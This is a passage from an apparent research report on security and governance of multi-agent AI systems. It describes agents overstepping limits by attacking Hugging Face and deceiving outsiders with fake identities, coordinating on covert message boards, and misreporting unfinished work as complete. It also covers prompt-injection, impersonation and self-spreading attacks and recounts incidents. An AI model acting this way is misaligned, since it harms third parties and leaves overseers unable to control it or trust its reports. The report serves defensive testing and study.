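Counting agents instead of people makes this easy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents per person. Running several agents isn't an attack in itself.

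### Caution that spreads between agents

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more cautious without being told to. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but began posting warnings about suspicious content. After the attacks set off a discussion, another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. New agents adopted the norm before they had encountered any attacks.

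The echoed wording suggests that the manifesto had some influence. How much is unclear, because Microsoft Research does not report refusal rates from before and after the manifesto, and agents that had seen several attacks might have become more cautious anyway.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested resistance of this kind under controlled conditions. They used an automated search to develop messages that lead an agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action and then pass the message on. Agents met in pairs and forgot everything between meetings except what they had saved in files. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune. The warning still worked against new messages developed specifically to overcome it. In many cases the warned agent also spread its resistance by persuading the infected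 agent to remove the message from its files.

Carelessness can spread in much the same way. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that just seeing other agents' posts can influence an agent, and that some agents went on to share details of family and personal history that nobody had asked for. On Microsoft's platform, the same voting system promoted both the manifesto and the false accusation. An operator who wants agents to follow a security norm should therefore write it into their instructions instead of waiting for agents to vote for it.

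### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, along with email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break them. Each agent's principal was its owner, the person who had set it up.

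The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal assistants. Shapira and colleagues state that their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which an agent is not meant for several users and untrusted people should have no direct access to the agent's chat channels. The agents could also run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

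The agents had no firm rule for whose instructions to follow. They carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and got a list of 124 emails, followed by the full text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Another complained that an agent had published his name, and he rejected each remedy as too little. The agent removed names from its memory and finally agreed to leave the chat server. It stood by that promise for over an hour, but immediately agreed to stay when its owner stepped in.

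Whether an agent detected someone impersonating its owner depended on the channel. When an attacker copied the owner's display name in an existing channel, the agent noticed that the permanent account number was different and refused the request. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt, it accepted the name alone as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and the attacker was able to reassign administrative access. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to have the agent send a defamatory message about an invented person to its entire mailing list. As with Microsoft's false accusation, the attacker's name did not appear.

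One attack targeted the group's rules. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a constitution for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The text was on a website where the researcher could keep editing it, and later additions included special days with their own rules of conduct and a list of banned members. The agent removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the constitution with another agent without being asked. The first agent initially refused about half of the time, but it eventually complied each time after the researcher reworded the instruction. The constitution needed a rule on who could amend it, and software to enforce that rule, because the agent treated whatever was on the page as the agreed text.

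Agents also turned short requests into long-running work. When a researcher asked two of them to keep responding to each other, they talked for about an hour before stopping on their own. An agent asked to monitor a file set up two background programs that would never end, then reported that the job was complete.

### Attacks that failed

Several attacks on the six agents failed. A researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast harmful instructions to other agents, first in disguised text and then inside an image. The agent decoded both and refused. Another agent had leaked emails to a stranger but refused to alter the stored emails for the same person, even though it had access to them.

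One agent passed its caution directly to another. The first had refused a researcher's request to move a file, while the second had agreed to do it. After they read each other's summaries, the first warned that the request looked like social engineering, and the second said it would refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no entry for this policy in the second agent's memory files, so it may not have outlasted the conversation. The manifesto on Microsoft's platform, by contrast, stayed on a forum where agents could reread it.

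In another failed attack, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them, claiming to have lost control of the owner's accounts. Both agents refused, but they then verified the owner's identity by sending a question to the account that an impostor had supposedly taken over. Each agent took the other's agreement as further proof, although both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other way of proving identity, so an owner who really had lost an account could not have regained control of the agents.

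### What the exercises can prove

Both exercises show that certain failures can happen, and one clear case is enough to show that. Neither estimates how often they happen. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their report. Microsoft Research reports that the relayed message reached all six agents, a small sample. For the fake auditors, it says only that many agents complied and some resisted.

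The Microsoft exercise is better evidence about effects that require many agents, such as pile-ons or the spread of a norm. *Agents of Chaos* had at most four agents on any chat server, and nearly all the attackers were people talking to one agent at a time. It is more informative about how an agent decides whom to obey. Shapira and colleagues also published their logs, so outsiders can check their account of each case.

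*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) measured how agents in simulated groups responded to one another while sorting security alerts. These measurements predicted the agents' average behaviour under later attacks, including in larger groups. An operator could use such predictions to decide which groups to attack first in a test. The method has worked on one kind of task so far, and it could not be tried with Qwen, Gemma and Phi models because the agents' responses varied too little.

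### Would access controls have stopped the attacks?

Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, disputes demonstrations that ignore its recommendations or give agents extra privileges, according to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), a conference page about his talk. In his view, a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner, an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox that limits what it can reach, and a team's agent should know only what the team may know. Steinberger has a product to defend, but these controls would have stopped much of what happened in *Agents of Chaos*. They would have done less on Microsoft's platform, whose purpose was to let agents deal with agents that belong to other people:

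| Attack | Most relevant control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Emails disclosed to a stranger | Instructions from the owner only | Attack blocked |
| Copied display name | Software checks the permanent account number | Blocked on that chat service |
| Editable constitution | Only the owner can change stored rules | Attack blocked |
| Message relayed through six agents | Software stops wallet data from leaving | No leak, but the message still circulates |
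| Fake auditors | Verified identities | One person can't pose as three |
| Request through an intermediary | Software stops medical data from leaving | No leak if the filter recognises the data |
| False accusation | None of these | Agents only posted, commented and voted |

Access controls also have to be set up correctly. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw's permission lists apply at several levels, with complicated rules for which list takes precedence. Users may loosen these permissions for convenience or make mistakes that an audit misses, since each entry can be valid even when the combination isn't what the user wanted.

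### Would newer models have resisted?

Most of the models in both exercises are now old, and some newer ones resist better. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested messages that spread an action, such as running an unknown program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly so, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test with a team of coding agents, GPT-5.4 was immune to a harmful ideology, so a model that resists one kind of message may still spread another. Steinberger says that stronger models handle isolated pieces of untrusted text better, but that repeated, unrestricted contact with an agent still gives attackers opportunities. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack spread through shared documents to 60–80% of agents running the later GPT-5.6 Luna. Strict limits on outbound connections would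 remove the attack's main mechanism.

Resistance that looks good in a single agent may also be too weak for a crowd. Suppose each infected agent passes a message to *m* others, and each of them accepts it and passes it on with probability *p*. As Papadopoulos and colleagues explain, the message tends to spread exponentially if

- *m* × *p* > 1

In Microsoft's relay, each agent chose one successor (*m* = 1), so the message could travel from agent to agent but not multiply. If 50 agents read every forum post, a message can multiply even when only 3% of readers pass it on (*p* = 0.03), because each post leads to an average of 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 new ones. A better model lowers *p*, and a limit on recipients lowers *m*.

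However, *p* may also fall when messages move to a forum. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a mock social network, and the search that had worked for private messages failed to find posts that kept spreading. The agents trusted posts less than private messages, and unrelated posts weakened the effect. Only a hybrid version had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. Posts can still draw in dozens of agents when each only has to add a comment, as the false accusation against Microsoft's agent shows.

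### The proposed repairs

Microsoft Research proposes limits on how far and how fast messages travel, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, checks that agents confirming a claim are independent, and records of who told what to whom. It reports no tests of these measures. The closest evidence comes from the platform's existing caps, which stopped the relay only after every agent in the group had leaked data. The warning in *Mind Viruses* passed a controlled test, but only against self-spreading messages, not false accusations or fake witnesses.

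If the platform had stopped every message at its third recipient, the relay would have reached three agents instead of six. Such a limit works only while the platform can recognise the message. The intermediary that collected the medical data wrote a new message, so a counter attached to the original would have restarted at zero. The platform could make each new message inherit the highest count among the messages its sender has recently read, but a busy agent would then soon be unable to send anything.

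An independence check might have caught the fake auditors, who wrote to one victim within eight seconds and vouched only for one another. A patient attacker could evade the check by spreading the messages over a week and registering the accounts through different people. The check would also have missed most of the false accusation, because many of the 42 agents in that thread were genuine participants with principals of their own. Their views still weren't independent, because they had read the same comments. Hiding comments and scores until an agent has given its own view, as in a private vote, would address this more directly, but it would also slow down genuine warnings.

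Quarantine has a similar gap, because agents can spread harm without being compromised. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a hijacked trading agent whose selling lowers the price, which leads other agents to sell for sound reasons of their own. Isolating compromised agents can't stop those other sales. Likewise, most of the agents that joined in the false accusation had received nothing from the attacker except through the forum.

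Records of who told what to whom would help investigators trace the medical data back through the intermediary. But to prevent the leak, the platform would have to show the victim where the request came from before the victim replied. To do that, software would have to work out which incoming message led the intermediary to write its questionnaire, which is hard when an agent reads many messages between two actions. The records would also reveal who talks to whom, which is part of what the fake auditors wanted, so the operator would have to restrict access to them.

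## What do real incidents show about missing or broken rules?

Real incidents reveal weaknesses that red teams didn't think to attack, because investigators start from the harm and work back to its cause. For each incident, it helps to ask which rule or assumption was in force, how it failed, who could have stopped the damage, and what test would have exposed the weakness in advance.

### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

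One of the clearest failures of a governing rule occurred at Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, and involved no language models. Members voted on proposals, with votes in proportion to the money they had deposited, and software carried out whatever they approved. In an emergency, a two-thirds majority could put a proposal into effect immediately if it had been filed at least a day earlier.

In April 2022, an attacker filed a proposal that would hand over the project's funds. After waiting a day, the attacker took out flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction. The attacker used about $1 billion of borrowed money to acquire more than two thirds of the votes, then passed the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loans. The project lost about $180 million.

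The software followed the rules as written. Those rules were based on the assumption that anyone with so many votes would have a lasting stake in the project. Members had a day to question the proposal, but no time to respond once the borrowed votes arrived.

A tester could have found this weakness by calculating whether an attack would be profitable. An attack on such a vote is profitable if a proposal can take more than it costs to hold a majority for as long as the rule requires. At Beanstalk, the attacker had to hold the majority for only one transaction, so the cost was small. If the project had counted only votes that members already held when a proposal was filed, the attacker would have needed the money for at least a day, and lenders normally want collateral for that. But new members couldn't have voted on pending proposals.

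### Agents meant to work alone at OpenAI

Beanstalk at least had a rule that software enforced. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests that depended on agents working separately, but nothing reliably kept them apart. The benchmark, ExploitGym, asks each agent to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), these agents gained access to parts of the platform's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

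Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. On July 8, the agent left a request for help in a shared service that supplied software packages to the agents. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents posted over a thousand messages, and by July 13 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

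Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents' instructions told them to use the specified flaw. Within hours they had worked out the flags without it, but they believed that a scorer would read the records of their runs and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed immediately. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They treated the rule as an obstacle rather than a limit on what they were allowed to do. Agents that expect a rule to be enforced may attack the enforcement, so a stress test should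 cover that too.

### The rules the agents made for themselves

The agents soon developed their own governing rules. They could post HOLD or STOP to make others wait, VETO a plan, or claim ownership of a shared resource. METR found that agents often followed these rules sensibly. One team had agreed that only one agent should write to a shared store. When a file vanished and that agent didn't respond, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case. It then announced a countdown and replaced the file when no one vetoed. The store's owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

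The same rules failed in familiar ways. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Silence counted as consent, so the short deadline determined the outcome. Another agent found that someone had changed its work despite a HOLD. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

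One agent became an orchestrator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that traced back to it. In some assignments, agents were asked to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Nobody had given the orchestrator authority over the others, so under a rule of attenuation it would have had none to pass on. Yet some agents gave up their principal's task because the group asked them to.

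In one case, an agent planned to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The first agent obeyed the veto, while many agents on the board were ignoring the limits in their instructions.

### No agent warned a human

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out, but such refusals were rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part in the attack.

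The remark about peers may not be typical. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The labelling agents marked 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. METR didn't check these labels in detail, and an agent can be influenced by others without writing that it was.

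No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of them thought reporting was not their job, others saw no way to do it, and none looked for one. A few instead posted warnings on the message board, to the same group they were warning about.

METR delegated this search to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The model could have missed a warning, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention one either. Security tools and Hugging Face's own disclosure revealed the attack. The refund desk's rule sheet has the same gap, because it lists which claims go to the supervisor but gives an agent no way to report another agent.

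### The warnings that people missed

OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and had gained internet access it should not have had. | Agents were still using a board a month later. |
| June 27 | A security alert led to a test in which agents were using an improvised board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
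| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic shut down the shared service, and agents had gained control of it. | OpenAI paused tests, wiped the service and resumed on July 7. |
| July 19–20 | Another alert pointed to the same kind of test. | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the attack. |

The wipe on July 6 erased every message, but agents had built new boards by July 8. The agent that started the main one didn't know of any earlier board. OpenAI later found that some of its models had occasionally improvised such channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. Clearing the messages didn't remove the habit or the impossible tasks, and the agents could still leave notes in a shared service.

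Some responders knew about the board in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp its existence or significance when they restarted the tests. This was a failed escalation among humans, because the people who saw the problem weren't the ones who could have acted on it. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, but most had already stopped by then. A large share of them, including all the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR couldn't determine why.

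Better monitoring would probably have helped. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous requests, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It had monitored agents' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work, not research runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

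That estimate was made in hindsight, and the June alert shows that staff can trace a problem and still let it continue. A change to the escalation rule may therefore matter more. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they now have to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop a test if nobody responds.

### Accounts left for later runs

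Runs that should have been separate also affected one another in a test that month by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge across 122 runs. It deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

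The agents coordinated in public. One left messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, but agents in different runs could still communicate through the open internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. If some agents misbehaved because they found another agent's accounts, those nine runs are not independent observations. AISI writes that most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

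In that effort, the agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. This was a Sybil attack on a review process, and the maintainer refused. The project's rule held because a person with the authority to approve code examined it, and approval didn't depend on how many people appeared to support it. AISI still describes the margin in several cases as narrow, since it depended on people being alert.

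AISI could have intervened earlier. The actions began on July 25, but general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until July 28. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. Nobody had arranged to monitor the test as it ran. AISI had also never told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because the need for that instruction hadn't been clear.

As at OpenAI, some tasks looked impossible. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But other agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had everything they needed, so faulty tasks don't fully explain the incident. AISI now checks that its tasks can be solved as intended and requires a specific reason for allowing internet access. In its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) adds that a test environment has to prevent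 harm even if the models misbehave.

### Testing Anderson's four lessons

Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, published an essay on August 26 that draws four lessons from recent incidents. METR and OpenAI published their findings the same day. The essay relies on earlier disclosures, so readers can check it against the two investigations.

Anderson argues that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. The evidence for this is good when it concerns agents' abilities. An agent's run ends once it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can't learn how that answer was scored. Agents on the board could get this information to the others. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, hackers used Claude to divide harmful work into harmless-looking tasks for several agents. This got past safeguards that judged each task separately.

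It is less clear that the group made its members behave worse. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that they were also more likely to take part if they had reasoned for longer. Individual faults may therefore largely explain which agents joined. The board better explains why hundreds of agents turned to the same target on the same day. After one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share of the board's agents attacking it rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%, though they may have been responding more to the opportunity than to one another's example.

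Anderson also warns that many copies of a model may start misbehaving together because they meet the same situation, much as assessors built on similar models make the same errors in a vote. Some of the best evidence comes from agents' independent inventions. Agents created two separate message boards about five hours apart, and two agents apparently came up with personal mailboxes without copying each other. A shared model made similar behaviour possible, but most copies never took part. The 1,200 agents on the main board were at most about 6% of those launched.

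The claim that rogue groups tend towards more ambitious goals has the weakest support. Anderson reasons that agents with ambitious goals need more help and so recruit more partners, that such goals spread more easily within a group, and that the most persistent groups survive attempts to remove them. But the OpenAI agents asked for help because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. Their methods escalated from asking for hints to attacking another company, but their main goal was still a passing score. The board's return is not good evidence that a persistent group survived either, since the new board's founder knew nothing of the old board.

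Finally, Anderson argues that developers have to balance the risks of poor coordination, conflict and collusion, because training that reduces one can increase another. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the research model for both persistence and collaboration. OpenAI believes that the habit of improvising channels came from training with an official collaboration tool. During one training run, unauthorised communication stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents should have kept to themselves, became much more frequent.

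This fits Anderson's argument but doesn't isolate the cause, because the same training also rewarded agents for exploiting other unintended tools. To isolate it, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the collaboration tool and one without. Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks shows the opposite danger, because its agents fought one another when they should have stopped to ask. Training agents only to ignore their peers might prevent another message board but lead to more of those fights.

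### Turning an incident into a test

An operator can turn an incident into a test by recreating the conditions that led to it, without giving agents any real target. OpenAI has built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In early experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of the original when the model ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This suggests clear limits help a great deal. But an evaluation of one agent can't show whether supposedly separate agents can communicate, or what they do once they can.

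The two incidents of July 2026 suggest a broader set of tests:

| Condition to recreate | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Two runs use the same service | Can one run read anything the other has written? |
| A task has no permitted solution | How many agents say so, and how many go out of bounds? |
| Messages show other agents breaking a rule | How many more agents break it than without the messages? |
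| An agent sees misconduct and has a way to report it | How many agents report it to a human? |
| Staff receive an ambiguous alert | Do they pause the work before the deadline? |

Two simple programs could run the first test without a language model, and that test would have exposed the missing separation at OpenAI. The last test is of people, who had the best chance to prevent the attack.

Agents that see a full message board may misbehave more than agents that see an empty one because they follow their peers' example or because the messages contain useful information. To separate these effects, testers could show one group an empty board, a second group only the technical information, and a third group the same information with signs that other agents were already using it. If the third group misbehaves more than the second, the likely reason is the peers' example.

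A replay also needs enough runs to catch rare problems. If Mythos 5's rate of 21% held in a replay, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of showing the problem at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in only one of its 35 runs, and at that rate ten runs would have about a 25% chance of showing it.

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects the replay is a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the AISI test with simulated targets. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar problems.

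Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A tester who dismissed such runs would have dismissed the original incident too, because the model's reasoning also called that a simulation while it was dealing with real people. Good behaviour in a replay is weaker evidence, because the agent may have recognised the test.

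## How is a stress test of the rules designed and run?

Replaying past incidents catches only failures that have already happened, so a stress test also has to look for new ones. Testers usually start with cheap checks on paper, move on to simulated work, and bring in human attackers last, because the methods find different faults:

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Dead ends and forbidden sequences, however rare | Poor judgement, and properties nobody wrote down |
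| Fault injection | Poor recovery from crashes, delays and lost data | Attackers who change tactics |
| Simulation | Problems that build up with time or workload | Anything the simulated world leaves out |
| Search by language-model attackers | Combinations of messages and faulty agents that people overlook | Attacks the searching model can't devise |
| Human red team | Unexpected uses of a rule, and weaknesses in human review | Rare failures, because people can try only so many cases |

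### From a rule sheet to states and transitions

The tester first writes down what each rule assumes, and later tries to break each assumption. At the refund desk, the three-out-of-five vote assumes that assessors err independently and that they all vote. The exemption for claims up to $200 assumes that a customer who wants $900 sends a single claim. The shared payment queue assumes that nobody fills it.

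Next, the tester rewrites the rules as the states a claim can be in and the permitted transitions between them:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Approved | The claim is for $200 or less. |
| Received | Vote | The claim is for more than $200 and up to $5,000. |
| Received | Supervisor | The claim is larger or unclear. |
| Vote | Approved | Three assessors approve. |
| Supervisor | Approved or rejected | The supervisor decides. |
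| Approved | Paid | The claim reaches the front of the queue. |

This exercise exposes two faults before any agent runs. An unclear claim for $180 meets two conditions, so the payment agent may pay a claim that the supervisor should decide. The rule sheet also doesn't define when a vote has failed, so a claim without three approvals stays in the vote.

### Checking the rules before any agent runs

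Suppose the shop sends every unclear claim to the supervisor and lets three rejections end a vote. A model checker will still find a dead end. If one assessor is offline and the other four split two to two, no transition is available and the claim waits forever. Those four can vote in 16 ways, and 6 of them end in this tie. The shop could fix this by sending any vote still open after a day to the supervisor.

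Checking a small set of rules is quick. The 48 protocols that Xia and colleagues checked had between 30 and 7.7 million distinct states, and the checker finished each one in under a minute. This speed depended on limits, such as a default maximum of three messages waiting in any channel. When a check took too long, the model repairing the protocol sometimes simplified it, which could remove behaviour that the task needed. Some groups still deadlocked because the running agents could take steps in a different order from the verified one.

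A model checker finds only breaches of properties that someone has written down. Five claims for $180 each satisfy the property that the desk never pays a claim above $200 without approval. To catch a customer who splits a large claim this way, the tester needs a property about customers, for example that nobody receives more than $200 in 30 days without approval. The checker then finds a breach with two claims. It will detect a customer who uses several accounts only if the tester's model lets one person hold more than one account.

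Some systems instead check messages while the agents run. Albayaydh and Zhao test each message against fixed conditions. This is practical in a live system, but it can't show in advance that the rules have no dead ends.

### The attacker's budget

Any rule fails against an attacker who controls everything, so the tester has to state what the attacker may use. A budget for the refund desk might be:

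| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Faulty agents | One of the five assessors |
| Identities | Five customer accounts |
| Knowledge | The rule sheet, but not the agents' instructions |
| Persistence | 100 claims over 30 days |

It is easy to underestimate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. A tester can also raise one limit on the attacker at a time until the rules fail. Knowing that the desk withstands one hostile assessor but not two is more useful than knowing only that it passed.

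### An honest baseline

Before adding faults, the tester runs the desk on ordinary claims with honest agents. Otherwise, it is impossible to tell which failures the faults caused. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, pair each faulty run with a clean run of the same task and calculate:

- Loss = runs that fail with the fault but succeed without it / runs that succeed without it

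Suppose the desk decides 180 of 200 test claims correctly under normal conditions, but gets 45 of those 180 wrong when an assessor's messages arrive late. The loss is 25%. The other 20 claims don't count, since the desk got them wrong even without the delay.

Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing the group with a single agent and, where possible, with a human team. If one agent handles claims just as well, the shop could avoid many of the risks by not using a group. The agents being tested need the same models, tools and instructions as the ones that will go into service, because a small change in wording can alter how a group behaves.

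### Scripted faults

Engineers have long tested computer systems by breaking parts of them on purpose. Chaos engineering, the practice of doing this to live services, grew out of tools at Netflix, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). *MA-Mesh* (2026) applies it to groups of agents by stopping agents mid-task, disturbing their prompts, and interfering with their inputs and outputs, separately and together.

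For each fault, the tester writes down the correct response before running the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several faults with their correct responses. For example, the orchestrator should retry and then escalate if an agent responds too late, and it should give the task to another agent if one crashes. At the refund desk, a tester could send the same approved claim twice and require the payment agent to pay only once.

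How long a fault lasts also matters, because retrying may fix a transient fault but only adds work if the fault is permanent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults, and bases its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories.

Faults that leave a message readable are especially dangerous. In more than 29,000 runs, Zhou and colleagues dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. When a message arrived with some of its content missing, that share rose to 76.2%. At the refund desk, if a message lost the line saying that the customer kept the bicycle, nothing in it would show the omission, and the assessor might never learn that fact.

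The route a message takes can matter more than the model that reads it. When a worker's evidence reached the deciding agent only through other agents, groups succeeded in about 3% of faulty runs. With a second, direct route, they succeeded in 53.0%. In a matched comparison, adding this route rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. The second route helped so much partly because Zhou and colleagues left it undamaged. When a fault affected every route, groups failed to recover the evidence.

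The tester also has to confirm that each fault took effect. In the main part of this study, 318 of 16,200 planned faults did not, usually because the run ended before reaching the chosen message. Counting these as faults the group survived would make it look more robust than it is. A tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records clean and faulty runs in the same format, but users have to compare them themselves.

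### Simulating a busy month

Some failures appear only after many claims. Suppose five assessors vote on 100 claims a day, each independently judges 80% of them correctly, and one stops voting. The other four will tie on 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 15.4% of the claims, so the repaired rule will send about 15 cases a day to the supervisor. If 30 other cases also arrive each day, the supervisor receives about 45 but can handle only 40, and the backlog grows by about five cases a day.

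The repair therefore removed a dead end but let an assessor overload the supervisor by not voting. The model checker missed this because it tested whether each claim could get a decision, not how many claims were waiting. A better repair is to call in a substitute assessor when a vote is missing, though this requires keeping one available.

A simulation can use real agents with invented customers and payments. Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method of testing before deployment, because agents may act differently after several rounds of interaction than at the start. The tester can also vary the number of agents or the workload to find the point at which the desk can no longer handle its work.

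### What to measure

A single success rate hides most of the damage an attack can do. A tester of the refund desk would record at least these six measures:

| Measure | Definition | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal | The desk pays 12 of 20 false claims, or 60%. |
| Exploitability | The most an attacker can gain by departing from the intended behaviour | A customer gains $900 by splitting a claim. |
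| Harm to others | Loss to everyone except the attacker | The shop loses $900, and honest customers wait longer. |
| Agents affected | Number of agents whose behaviour the attack changes | One false document misleads three assessors. |
| Time to recovery | Time from the end of the attack until the group meets its targets again | A backlog of 800 cases takes 80 days to clear if the supervisor has 10 spare reviews a day. |
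| Cost without an attack | Loss of performance that a defence causes in normal use | Requiring four approvals instead of three cuts correct approvals of justified claims from 94.2% to 73.7%. |

In practice, a test can only put a lower limit on exploitability, because a better attacker might gain more than the tester's best attack did. In the backlog example, five days of flooding could slow the desk for months, so even a short attack can do lasting harm.

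### A fixed list of attacks

Scripted faults represent accidents well, but deliberate attacks need their own tests. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025; published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026) provides a ready-made set of 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks. The set is for groups of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Three of the six attack types use planted instructions or false claims of authority, and the other three use agents that sabotage the work, collude or contradict each other.

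Across ten models, instructions added to the user's request worked in about 82% of cases when an orchestrator led the group. False claims of authority were equally successful when agents passed the work among themselves. Collusion rarely succeeded in more than 16% of cases, partly because of the scoring. Several runs counted as failures even though one of the two colluding agents had completed its harmful task.

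Kavathekar and colleagues also score each group on harmless tasks, because a group that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Their combined score matches the harmonic mean of safety *S* and performance on harmless tasks *P*:

- Combined score = 2 × *S* × *P* / (*S* + *P*)

A group that blocks every attack but completes no work scores zero. The score weights safety and usefulness equally, which may not suit a desk that handles large payments.

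### Attackers that adapt

An attacker that learns from failed attempts is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, ACL 2025) describes one called Agent-in-the-Middle. It intercepts the messages sent to one agent, inserts instructions suited to that agent's role, and revises them as the conversation develops, all without controlling any member of the group.

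In one experiment, the attacker tried to make groups of GPT-4o agents give altered answers to biology questions. The result depended heavily on how the agents communicated and which one the attacker chose:

| Arrangement | Agent whose messages the attacker intercepts | Attack success |
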